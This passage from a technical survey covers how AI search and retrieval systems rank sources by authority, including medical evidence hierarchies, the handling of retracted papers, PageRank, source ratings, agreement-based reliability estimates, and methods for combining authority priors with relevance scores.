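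M. Hassan Murad and colleagues proposed a compromise in *New evidence pyramid* (2016). They made the lines between study designs wavy to show that a good study of one type can outrank a poor study of the next. They also took systematic reviews off the top and redrew them as a lens for examining the other studies. A review of ten bad trials is still based on bad trials, so it shouldn't rank higher just because it is a review. One reply is that the old pyramid remains good advice on where to look first. A doctor with five minutes, or a language model with room for five passages, will usually learn more from a review than from one of the trials in it.

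The label can also be false. In September 2026 a journal withdrew a "comprehensive systematic review" of small language models in healthcare. According to the notice (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026, *Retraction*), 25 of the review's 35 included studies were entries marked "[Placeholder]" that matched no identifiable publication. The authors accepted these findings but wanted to correct the paper rather than withdraw it. Until the withdrawal, a system that ranked sources by study type would have put the paper in its top tier.

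### Guidelines, drug labels, journals and subscription references

A search on a health question often returns documents that have no level in the evidence pyramid because they are not studies. Their standing depends on how their publishers select and check the content.

A good clinical guideline panel commissions a systematic review, rates the evidence and declares its members' conflicts of interest, while a poor guideline only presents expert opinion in a formal format. Even a good guideline contains some recommendations that rest only on opinion, so an AI system should use the certainty rating of the individual recommendation.

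A regulator approves the text of a drug's label, the official prescribing information, so the label is the authority on which uses are approved and at what doses. A label may omit a use only because the manufacturer never applied for it, so the omission isn't evidence that the drug doesn't work for that use. As with an approval notice, newer studies can correct the label's side-effect figures.

Peer review at journals filters out some errors, but the same issue may contain a large trial, a case report and an editorial, so a journal's name is a poor guide to a paper's place in the hierarchy. Subscription references such as UpToDate are secondary commentary written by physicians and updated by editors. Many of the recommendations in these references have GRADE-style ratings.

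Librarians have a separate pyramid for such sources, called 6S, which ranks them by how much appraisal somebody has already done. Single studies are at the bottom, systematic reviews are in the middle, and guidelines and subscription references are near the top. Librarians use the pyramid to decide where to start looking. A search system could do the same by answering from a current guideline, then opening the review behind it for the size of the effect and the certainty. If the review is newer than the guideline, the system should check whether the conclusion has changed. Guidelines can also depart from the evidence for other reasons, which a later section covers.

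### Can models match expert reviewers?

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane's reviewers when given the same studies. The researchers turned findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions about whether one treatment led to more, less or the same amount of an outcome compared with another. The model could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The models received full text for the 114 of 329 articles that were free to reuse and abstracts for the rest.

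Of the 24 models tested, which had 7 to 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek V3 did best with 62.4%, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Reasoning models were not consistently better than ordinary ones, and extra training on medical text usually made a model worse. Models did better when Cochrane had rated the evidence as more certain. They did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect", which they tended not to choose. These two results probably reflect the same weakness, since reviewers tend to call an effect uncertain when the evidence is poor.

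The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade the evidence, but the pattern persisted. This result is useful to anyone designing a search tool because it suggests that describing the hierarchy in a prompt doesn't make a model apply it.

Another result, which Polzak and colleagues took as a sign that models don't question what studies report, is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study individually supported the review's answer, and on 41% where none did. Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which answer each study supported, so the 92% partly measures the model's agreement with itself. The 41% is about twice what guessing would achieve, so the model may have combined studies sensibly in some cases. It may also have seen the reviews in training.

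The comparison with experts isn't quite fair either. Cochrane's reviewers look for flaws in the full paper, while the models often had only an abstract, which may not mention those flaws. A model can also match a review whose conclusion is out of date. One sample question is whether a device that closes a hole in the heart prevents more strokes than drugs do. The expected answer, from a 2015 review, is that there is no difference, but trials published in 2017 found that the device prevents strokes in some patients.

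### What models remember about evidence

Wang and Chen ran a larger test, mostly of how well models answer without looking anything up. GPT-4o wrote questions and answers from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. The researchers checked 100 of the question-answer pairs by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the source. GPT-5 then answered 67.8% correctly from memory, and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. When the models had to identify the quality of the evidence on a five-level scale, GPT-5 was right 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%.

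GPT-5 rated certainty from memory, without seeing the evidence, so the 38.8% shows that such ratings are unreliable but doesn't measure how well the model appraises evidence. Its accuracy was also higher on the most-cited reviews (about 79%) than on the least-cited (about 59%). Citation count is a poor guide to a review's quality, so a model's familiarity with a finding shouldn't count as evidence for it.

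The researchers then gave the model abstracts to read for questions it had got wrong. It answered 79% correctly with the abstract of the right review, 23% with the three most relevant other abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and 10% with a random abstract. Papers on the right subject were much less useful than the right paper. *MetaSyn* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write such reviews, similarly points out that a study on the right topic may still have the wrong design, patients or comparison.

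The model rated American Heart Association recommendations in roughly the right order, but its scores were too close together. Level A recommendations, which rest on several trials or on pooled analyses, averaged 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 for evidence quality, while those based on limited data or expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8. A search system that used these scores as weights would give expert opinion about nine-tenths as much weight as a set of trials.

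Models do better on narrower tasks. *PARIS* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models judged the risk of bias in 30 trials, one type of bias at a time, and agreed with experts on 84.5% to 89.5% of the judgements. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models matched experts at appraising research on microbes that cause cancer. The experts often differed with each other. At least two of the three agreed on 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but their score on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.34, though the measure can be harsh with so few raters. A model that reads a paper and answers one specific question about it may be a reasonable assistant for GRADE's separate steps, even if it is poor at reaching the overall verdict.

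### Building the hierarchy into retrieval

If models don't apply the hierarchy when prompted, a developer can apply it before the model sees the documents. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-R2*, did this in the reranking step. Their system first shortlists documents by relevance, then gives each one an evidence level *e*, from 1 (best) to 9, and calculates:

score = (10 − e) × g × (1 + αu)

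*g* is how well the type of document suits the type of question, *u* is how much the document helps a small model to answer, and *α* sets how much *u* counts. A level 1 document scores nine times as high as a level 9 document with the same *g* and *u*. When documents contradict each other, the system drops the lower-rated ones.

The researchers tested four open models on medical exams and diagnosis problems. The models' average accuracy rose from 53.3% with ordinary RAG to 60.4%. Adding only the reranker to ordinary RAG raised accuracy by 1 to 8 points, and the smallest model gained the most. But the reranker combines all three criteria, so the hierarchy's share of the gain is unknown.

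The rule for contradictions is risky because it applies the plain pyramid without GRADE's corrections. If the system treated the two smoking studies as contradictory, it would delete the cohort of 34,439 doctors and keep the trial of advice.

Much of the same team built the hierarchy into training instead. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R3*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for good behaviour. One reward depended on the evidence levels of the documents the model retrieved:

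reward = average of (7 − e)

Another model, DeepSeek-V3, assigns *e* a value from 1 to 6. Without this reward, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 56.0 to 54.2. This is the cleanest measurement of what the hierarchy adds. The whole training method had raised the same model's score from 28.7 to 56.0, so the evidence reward accounted for less than 2 of the 27 points gained. Repeating the training might also change a gap that small.

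Both systems were tested mainly on questions with one agreed answer, such as those in licensing exams. Textbooks usually give that answer as readily as trials do, so higher-ranked evidence has little chance to improve the scores. The scores also don't measure whether the answers cited stronger evidence or admitted uncertainty, which are the main reasons to use a hierarchy.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of tier in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*. Three language models extracted facts from Chinese diabetes guidelines, such as that patients with high uric acid should use diuretics with caution. The system scored each fact on how well it fitted an expected format, how many of the models had found it, how many passages supported it, and whether a person had checked it. It sorted the facts into core, extended and exploratory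 tiers. In search, quality counted for 40% of a fact's score and relevance for 60%. The prompt told the model to rely mainly on core facts and not to present exploratory ones as definite.

The researchers wrote 301 questions that each required particular facts from the collection. The full system omitted required facts in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 16.3% for the same model without retrieval, and contradicted the guidelines in 2.7%, also down from 16.3%. Most of that gain probably came from having the guidelines at all. Ranking by quality cut omissions from 8.3% to 5.0%, or about ten questions. Adding the tiers to the prompt cut contradictions from 4.7% to 2.7%, or about six questions, which could be due to chance.

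GLM-4-Plus both wrote and judged the answers, which might have inflated the results. But two clinicians who didn't know which system had produced each answer also rated the full system higher, at 4.68 out of 5 against 4.21 for the model alone.

These tiers rate how reliably the software copied a fact from a guideline, not how strong the medical evidence is. A recommendation based on expert opinion goes into the core tier if all three models extract it and a reviewer confirms the wording. A system would need a second label for the guideline's own certainty rating.

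*META-RAG* (2025) describes a design closer to GRADE. It reranks studies by how reliable they are, how closely their results agree, and whether they apply to the patient. These criteria correspond roughly to GRADE's checks for bias, inconsistency and indirectness.

### Retracted papers

A journal can retract, or withdraw, a paper after discovering fraud or serious error. The wording may stay the same, as with a repealed statute, so an embedding model can't distinguish an unmarked copy from a valid paper.

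People make this mistake too. Thelwall (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns*, notes that retracted papers continue to receive citations, most of them positive. In his study, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns. None of the reports mentioned the problems, according to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), but The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that five mentioned that the paper was part of a controversy. When the researchers asked about specific claims from retracted papers, ChatGPT judged them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time.

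Language models mostly can't tell from memory whether a paper has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models, with no web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile papers that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models wrongly said that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. But when each model read the full text of papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", the models noticed the retraction in eight of nine cases, though there were only three such papers. This suggests that attaching the warning to the text a model reads would be an easy improvement.

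Search tools can look up whether a paper has been retracted, but in 2025 they often didn't. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 answered all five questions correctly for eight papers, Claude for seven, and ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for six. Three tools sold for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, didn't do so for any paper.

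The test of topic overviews was lenient in that a tool passed if it didn't mention the retracted paper, even if it had failed to find it. SciSpace still presented retracted papers without a warning in eight of the 15 cases, and Copilot, which did best, did so in two.

Better data can prevent many citations of retracted papers. In June 2025 MIT Technology Review questioned several research tools about 21 retracted papers, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. Ai2 ScholarQA cited 17 of them, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without a warning. Consensus cited 18, but only 5 in a later test, after the company added retraction data from publishers and Retraction Watch, which maintains a database of retracted papers.

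A model is sometimes right to name a retracted paper. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three models which study had reached a particular conclusion from each. The right response was to name the paper and warn the user. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in about 47. Grok 3 based 69 answers on them and pointed it out in 32. (The paper gives 53 instead of 69 in one place, but its other counts fit 69.) DeepSeek-V3 based only one answer on a retracted paper, but it invented references in 82.

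Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools should exclude or label retracted papers by default, and that general assistants should label them, since users may have good reasons to ask about a retracted paper. Lowering a retracted paper's rank is less safe. The librarian Aaron Tay suspects that some academic search tools do this. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, he describes a retracted paper that still surfaced easily, perhaps because its many citations offset the penalty. He also points out that if a user uploads an old PDF without a watermark, the tool may be unable to detect the retraction.

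A language model is a poor substitute for looking up whether a paper has been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which researchers asked 21 chatbots to identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. The chatbots were unreliable and gave different answers when the researchers repeated the prompt.

*Dead Science Walking* proposes a simple score for AI systems:

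score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 0.95. Retracted papers are rare on most subjects, so most answers will score close to 1, and the score is informative mainly on contested or fraud-prone questions.

A retraction doesn't always mean the finding was wrong. One of the 15 papers in the test by Labenbacher and colleagues was a large 2013 trial of the Mediterranean diet. *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because staff had not assigned all the participants at random, and published a new analysis with similar results. A system that excludes the retracted paper needs to find the new analysis.

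A retraction can also weaken other papers that relied on the retracted one. If a systematic review pooled a fraudulent trial, the review's text and label stay the same until its authors update it. To catch the problem, a system would have to check the status of the included trials as well as the review's own, much as a lawyer uses a citator to check the cases a judgment relies on.

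## How a system estimates a source's authority

Law and medicine rank documents by existing labels, such as "Supreme Court" or "randomised trial". Most web pages have no such label, so a system that searches the open web has to estimate each source's standing. It can count links, look up ratings compiled by people, have a language model rate the source, or check how often the source agrees with others. The result is usually an authority prior, a weight that a document gets because of its source, regardless of the question.

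### Counting links

PageRank starts from a map of which pages link to which. Each page shares its own score equally among the pages it links to, and a page's score is mostly the sum of the shares it receives:

PR(v) = (1 − α) / N + α × Σ PR(u) / L(u)

The sum covers every page *u* that links to page *v*. *L(u)* is the number of links on page *u*, *N* is the number of pages on the map, and *α* is usually 0.85. The formula describes an imaginary surfer who follows a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. *PR(v)* is the share of time the surfer spends on *v*. Because the scores depend on each other, a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they stop changing.

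A link from a high-scoring page can be worth far more than one from a low-scoring page. If a university page has a score of 0.003 and three outgoing links, each link passes on 0.001 (before multiplying by α). If a blog page has a score of 0.0002 and ten outgoing links, each passes on 0.00002, so it would take 50 such links to match one from the university page.

*The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), the original paper on PageRank, describes the method as measuring "the human interest and attention devoted to" web pages. Attention is not the same as authority, because a page gains as much when people link to it to mock it as when they link to recommend it.

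The difference is clear in the PageRank scores in Yao and colleagues' benchmark, which rate 10,000 websites from 0 to 9. The 378 government sites average 5.68 and the 160 education sites 5.64, while the 34 social media sites average 6.00. The education department of China's Xinjiang region scores only 2. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank can be slow to recognise new sources and that it undervalues some official sites because few other sites link to them. A local government's website, for example, may be the definitive source on local rules even if almost nobody outside the area has a reason to link to it.

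Spammers can also inflate a score by building networks of sites that link to each other. Common Crawl, which publishes an open archive of the web, warns about this and considers another measure, harmonic centrality, harder to manipulate. A site's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/*d* over every other site, where *d* is the number of links on the shortest path between the two.

It is unclear whose PageRank the benchmark uses. Yao and colleagues describe their labels as Google Toolbar PageRank, a score that Google showed in a browser toolbar until 2016, according to Search Engine Watch's *Google is killing off PageRank from its Toolbar* (2016). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2020) reports that a Google employee later said the company had not calculated this score since about 2014, though Google still uses PageRank internally. But the footnote on the labels points to Open PageRank, a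 separate service that uses Common Crawl's link data, according to Public APIs' *Open Page Rank*. Some labels also look wrong. Spotify has a score of 0, which is hard to believe for such a well-known site and may mean that its data was missing.

### Ratings compiled by people

A system can look up a retrieved site's rating in a curated list instead of calculating one. Somebody rates each publisher, or each type of publisher, on the list. Several of the audits used ratings of this kind from Media Bias/Fact Check.

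The main weakness of ratings is coverage, since only about a fifth of the sites in Aral and colleagues' audit had one. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the trade-off between a curated collection, which a service can trust but which can't answer every question, and open web search, which finds something on almost any question but at uneven quality.

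Rating publishers by type covers far more sites than rating each one individually, because a system only has to recognise the type. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gave each type of source a fixed reliability weight in a collection of 120 health documents. The test assumed that a document's metadata identifies low-credibility sources, but on the open web a supplement seller can call itself an institute.

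Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, built the most detailed set of tiers, which rates six types of source separately for each of ten subjects. The scores run from 1 (unsuitable) to 5 (well suited). These are four of the ten rows:

| Subject | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
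| Law | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Code and data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyday life | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Forums score 5 on code because programmers test each other's answers on sites such as Stack Overflow, while official documentation can lag behind practice. Seo and colleagues set the scores themselves, then asked 100 specialists, ten per subject, to rate the same pairings of source type and subject independently. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94, and no pairing's scores differed by two points or more.

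Seo and colleagues then scored 761,495 citations from ten AI models, which had answered 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange communities in March and April 2026. GPT-4o-mini sorted each cited page by subject and type. Overall, 27.1% of citations scored 1 or 2. The share was 8.0% for GPT-5 and 30.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and it nearly doubled for most models on medicine, law and finance.

The tiers clearly improve on a single list, but they are still coarse. In law, a journal article scores the same as a statute, although a court must follow the statute and can ignore the article. The "official body" type includes non-profits, so an anti-vaccine charity would presumably get a 5 on medicine. The score also depends on the subject of the cited page, not the subject of the question, so a lifestyle blog that a model classed as "everyday life" could score 4 even if an AI tool cited it for medical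 advice.

### Asking a language model

Language models have read a great deal about well-known publishers, so a developer can simply ask one to rate a site. Yao and colleagues tested how well this works in two parts of their benchmark, DomainAuth and EntityAuth. (The experiment on yes/no questions described earlier is the third.)

DomainAuth uses the 10,000 websites with PageRank labels. The five open models from that experiment judged these sites in three ways. In pointwise judging, the model scored one site at a time from 0 to 9. In pairwise judging it compared two sites, and in listwise judging it compared a whole list. For pairs and lists, the model either ordered the sites directly or scored each one, and scoring usually worked better.

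The table shows how closely each method's order matched PageRank's on lists of ten sites. A correlation of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relation. The pairwise method compares only some of the possible pairs, 35 per list by my count of the design.

| Method | Model calls per list | Qwen3-32B, address only | Qwen3-32B, with page text | Llama-3-8B, address only | Llama-3-8B, with page text |
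|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Pairwise, scoring | 35 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Listwise, scoring | 1 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

The best result was 0.75, from Qwen3-32B with pairwise scoring. Listwise scoring came within 0.01 of it using a small fraction of the compute. The 0.75 probably overstates how well the models would rank typical sites, because each test list contained one site from each of the ten levels. Most sites cluster at the low end, where they are harder to tell apart.

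Giving the models text from each site mostly made their judgements worse, especially when they judged sites in lists. Yao and colleagues suggest that long, varied text makes a model focus on surface features such as style. But text helped when two sites had similar PageRank scores. On pairs at most two points apart, Qwen3-32B agreed with PageRank 35.6% of the time from the address alone and 75.1% with text. On pairs at least five points apart, it agreed about 99% of the time without text.

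The 35.6% accuracy is odd because guessing would give about 50%. Ties might explain it if the researchers counted them as errors, but the model did hardly better (37.3%) when it had to pick one site. It seems to have systematically preferred the site with the lower PageRank, possibly because it favoured official sites with few links. If so, some of its "errors" were good judgements.

Yao and colleagues make a similar argument about government sites. Qwen3-14B, judging one address at a time, rated these sites 8.97 out of 9 on average, more than three points above their PageRank. The researchers conclude that the model was right and PageRank wrong, since only official bodies can register such addresses. That is plausible for the Xinjiang education department. But if PageRank is wrong about official sites, correlation with PageRank is a poor measure of how well models judge authority.

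The model gave government sites an average score of 8.97, which means it gave almost all of them the top score. It was applying a rule based on web addresses, which can't distinguish a health ministry from a town council as a source on vaccines. It gave social media sites 8.44, apparently because it recognised the brands.

EntityAuth covers 22,000 basketball players, films and songs. It labels each by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it, sorted into ten levels on a logarithmic scale. The best correlations were 0.90 for films, 0.89 for players and 0.53 for songs. Yao and colleagues included this test because people trust a claim more when it comes from a recognised expert or institution. But the prompt defined authority as public recognition and fame, so the test measures how well models identify fame, which does not establish expertise in a subject.

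### Agreement between sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability without links, ratings or a model's opinion of the publisher. Their method, RA-RAG, which they presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, relies on the idea that accurate sources tend to give the same answer while inaccurate ones make different mistakes. It works as follows:

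1. Prepare a set of factual questions. The main experiments used 200.
2. For each question, retrieve documents from one source at a time and have a language model answer from those alone. If the documents don't support the answer, replace it with "I don't know". Group answers that mean the same thing.
3. Give every source a weight of 1.
4. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and treat the answer with the highest total as true.
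5. Calculate each source's reliability, *w*, as the number of its answers that match the winning answers, divided by the number of questions it answered.
6. Convert the reliability into a new weight, *v*, where *N* is the number of sources:

v = N × w − 1

7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the weights stop changing.

The conversion in step 6 gives zero weight to a source that is right as often as random guessing. With *N* possible answers, that is 1/*N* of the time, so *v* = *N* × 1/*N* − 1 = 0. A source that is right less often gets a negative weight.

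Suppose a transport department, a newspaper and a driving school each publish the speed limits on five roads. The system doesn't know the true limits:

| Road | True limit | Department | Newspaper | Driving school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 70 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 25 |

In the first round every source has one vote, and the majority is right about all five roads. The department agrees with the majority on all five, the newspaper on four and the driving school on two. Their reliabilities are 1, 0.8 and 0.4, so their new weights are 2, 1.4 and 0.2. A second round picks the same limits, so the weights stop changing.

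The weights help on a sixth road, where the department gives 45 and the other two give 50. A simple majority would choose 50, but the weighted vote chooses 45, by 2 to 1.6.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on nine artificial sources, some of which were right 90% of the time and the rest only 10%. With five unreliable sources and Llama-3-8B as the model, RA-RAG answered 67.2% of one set of questions correctly, compared with 55.7% for a simple majority vote and 40.9% for ordinary RAG. With seven unreliable sources, RA-RAG answered 55.8% correctly, the same as a version given each source's true reliability, while the simple majority vote fell to 32.7%.

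Two good sources could outvote seven bad ones because of how the researchers built the test. They created each source independently and drew each wrong answer at random from nine options. Two good sources that both cover a question give the same right answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Two bad ones are both wrong also 81% of the time, but their wrong answers match in only a ninth of those cases, so they agree on a falsehood 9% of the time.

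The researchers also tested the method on real claims, using GPT-4o-mini and the top 20 Google News results for each claim. For one politician, the method estimated a reliability of 0.175, compared with 0.165 based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The figures were 0.539 and 0.606 for a second politician, and 0.660 and 0.738 for an account that posts breaking news on X. These results are encouraging, but PolitiFact had already checked the politicians' claims, so the search may have found the verdicts themselves or articles based on them. Hwang and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, which have few sources to compare. It would also be slow to detect that somebody had hacked a reliable account.

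### When sources copy each other

Now suppose the newspaper stops checking the limits and reprints the driving school's list. Both now give 60, 45, 30, 70 and 25, and they outvote the department on roads 1, 2 and 4. The method treats the wrong limits as true and scores the sources against them:

| Source | Actually right | Estimated reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 100% | 40% | 0.2 |
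| Newspaper | 40% | 100% | 2 |
| Driving school | 40% | 100% | 2 |

The estimate is backwards. Repeating the steps doesn't correct it, because the copied answers now outweigh the department's by 4 to 0.2. On a new road, the system will choose the other two sources' answer over the department's, whatever limit they give.

Inferring reliability from agreement can also fail on real data. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) studied 13 AI agents answering 160 multiple-choice exam questions. The mathematics is similar for websites. Six of the agents ran on the same model, Llama 3.2, so they often made the same mistakes, and they were right only 43% to 49% of the time. Dawid–Skene, a classic method that infers reliability from agreement, ranked this group first. Its reliability estimates had a correlation of −0.62 with the agents' true accuracy, and it answered 50.0%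 of questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for a simple majority vote.

One remedy is to count related sources as a single vote. When Berti-Equille did this, accuracy rose to 71.6%, and in one version the correlation with true accuracy rose to 0.94. In the speed-limit example, the department and the copied list would tie at one vote each, which is better than a confident error.

The system first has to know which sources are related. Looking for shared mistakes fails to detect copying when the copiers are in the majority, because the system has already accepted their mistakes as true. Berti-Equille got better results from knowing which agents shared a model, or from how often two agents gave the same answer, right or wrong. For websites, shared ownership and near-identical text would be comparable clues.

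Discounting related sources can also do harm. When the largest group of related agents was also the most accurate, counting it as one vote usually made the answers worse, and Berti-Equille found no reliable way to tell when this was the case without some known answers. Having 20 known answers helped a great deal, and simply choosing the best agent then gave 80.5% accuracy. For a search system, this suggests that checking 20 facts from each major source by hand may help more than a cleverer voting formula. Checking also helps against deliberately manufactured agreement, which a later section covers.

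### One score per site

PageRank, a model's rating of an address and RA-RAG's weights, as these researchers used them, all give each source a single score for all topics. Such scores can't reproduce the figures from Seo and colleagues, in which an official body should rank above a forum in medicine (5 against 1) but below it in programming (4 against 5). Yao and colleagues give the example of a respected academic blog that has a lower PageRank than a news aggregator but is a better source on its own subject.

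A site may also contain very different kinds of pages. *DREAM* (2026), a benchmark for AI research reports, has a language model grade each domain once per report, from 9–10 for government agencies and leading academic institutions down to 1–3 for social media and unverified blogs. Every page on nature.com therefore gets the same grade, whether it is a trial, an opinion piece or a retracted paper.

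The choice of what to treat as one site can change which source ranks first. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) counted the sources that AI answers cited in several languages. For Lithuanian, the leading source changed when the count combined subdomains, which are sections of a site with their own addresses.

In *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates individual pages from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, and whether the author and owner are identifiable. The researchers used it on 3,996 pages that 12 search and AI systems returned for 100 questions, and GPT-5's sources scored highest overall. One of the researchers, Yiying Zhang, is also affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

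The model judge learned from only 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand. Its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the measure, and were least accurate for freshness. The rubric suits articles better than official texts. A section of the traffic code has no named author with a biography, so it would probably lose points for author accountability, and it could lose more for a cluttered layout.

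*ReliableRAG* (2026) uses a language model to rate the credibility of each document from 0 to 10, then to rate each short statement extracted from it on the same scale. In one example, a Wikipedia passage describes a handshake deal that let the University of Oregon base its mascot on Donald Duck, while a false document claims the character was Mickey Mouse.

When the model scored whole documents, it rated a credible one above an unreliable one 86% of the time. For single statements the figure was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. A single statement gives the model much less evidence than a whole document, so the score depends more on what the model learned in training. Hwang and colleagues object to relying on that training to judge documents, because retrieval is meant to supply information the model lacks.

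## How authority is combined with relevance

A system that has estimated each source's authority must decide how much weight to give it relative to how well each document fits the question. It can multiply the two scores, discard low-authority sources before answering, use authority only to break ties, or put the most authoritative documents first in the prompt. These methods differ mainly in how far authority can override relevance. Small experiments have found large gains from multiplying and filtering, but under conditions that favoured both methods. Two recent legal AI systems rank courts or statutes by authority, but neither team's tests show what effect the ranking has.

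### Multiplying similarity by a prior

The simplest method multiplies a document's similarity to the question, *s*, by its source's authority prior, *λ*:

score = s × λ

Suppose a driver asks about the speed limit on a highway. The legislature's page has a similarity of 0.70, and a blog post that happens to use the driver's wording has 0.80. Here are the scores with two different sets of priors:

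| Priors (official page, blog) | Official page | Blog | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.48 | Official page |
| 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Blog |

Both sets favour the official page, but only one puts it on top. In general, the official page (*o*) beats the blog (*b*) when s_o × λ_o is greater than s_b × λ_b. Dividing both sides by s_o × λ_b gives the condition:

λ_o / λ_b > s_b / s_o

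The right-hand side is 0.80 / 0.70, or about 1.14. Priors of 1.0 and 0.6 have a ratio of 1.67, which exceeds 1.14, but priors of 1.1 and 1.0 have a ratio of only 1.1. Only the ratio matters, so doubling every prior would not change the ranking.

The ratio also determines how much relevance the system will give up for authority. With a ratio of 1.67, any official page with a similarity above 0.48 beats this blog, even if the page barely addresses the question. With a ratio of 1.1, the page needs a similarity of about 0.73.

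The same priors can adjust the ranking slightly in one search and override relevance in another. If every document on the shortlist has a similarity between 0.60 and 0.80, a ratio above 1.33 between priors sorts the list purely by authority. If the similarities all fall between 0.75 and 0.80, a ratio of 1.07 is enough, so even 1.1 ignores relevance completely. A developer therefore can't choose sensible priors without looking at the similarity scores. The scores also need to be positive. Some rerankers give poor matches negative scores, and multiplying −2 by 0.6 gives −1.2, which moves the low-authority document up.

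### The July 2026 reranking study

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested multiplication on their 120 health documents. They set the priors by hand:

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

These are strong priors. A peer-reviewed paper's prior is about 3.2 times that of an AI-generated page, so a paper with a similarity of 0.26 would outrank an AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.80.

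For each of ten questions, the system retrieved the 15 most similar documents, multiplied their similarity scores by the priors and kept the top five. Of the 50 documents kept, 36 were relevant (a precision@5 of 0.72), compared with 24 (0.48) when the system ranked by similarity alone. The researchers did not test for statistical significance and call the results exploratory.

The large gain is odd because the researchers labelled documents as relevant by topic, regardless of source, and the priors don't depend on topic. Priors like these can improve topical precision only if the relevant documents come mostly from highly rated sources. That seems to have been true of this collection but may not be of others.

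The researchers also planted ten misleading documents, written to resemble the questions closely. These took 16 of the 50 places when ranked by similarity alone and 14 when the priors were added, and on two questions the number went up. This is a weak result given that the test favoured the method, since every misleading document had a label with a low prior. A prior can only demote a bad document if the shortlist contains a better-rated one to replace it, which may often not have been the case in a collection of 120 documents.

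The most useful result is a comparison of three sets of priors on four of the questions. When the highest and lowest priors were 0.25 apart, precision rose only from 0.50 to 0.55. When they were 0.65 apart, as in the table, it rose to 0.80, and a gap of 0.89 did no better. This is what we would expect from the condition above. Narrow priors reorder only documents of similar relevance. Once the gap is wide enough to put the list in order of authority, widening it has no effect. But the four questions have only 20 places in total, so the rise to 0.80 comes from six documents.

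### Adding the scores instead

Some systems use a weighted sum, where *w* is the weight on authority:

score = (1 − w) × relevance + w × authority

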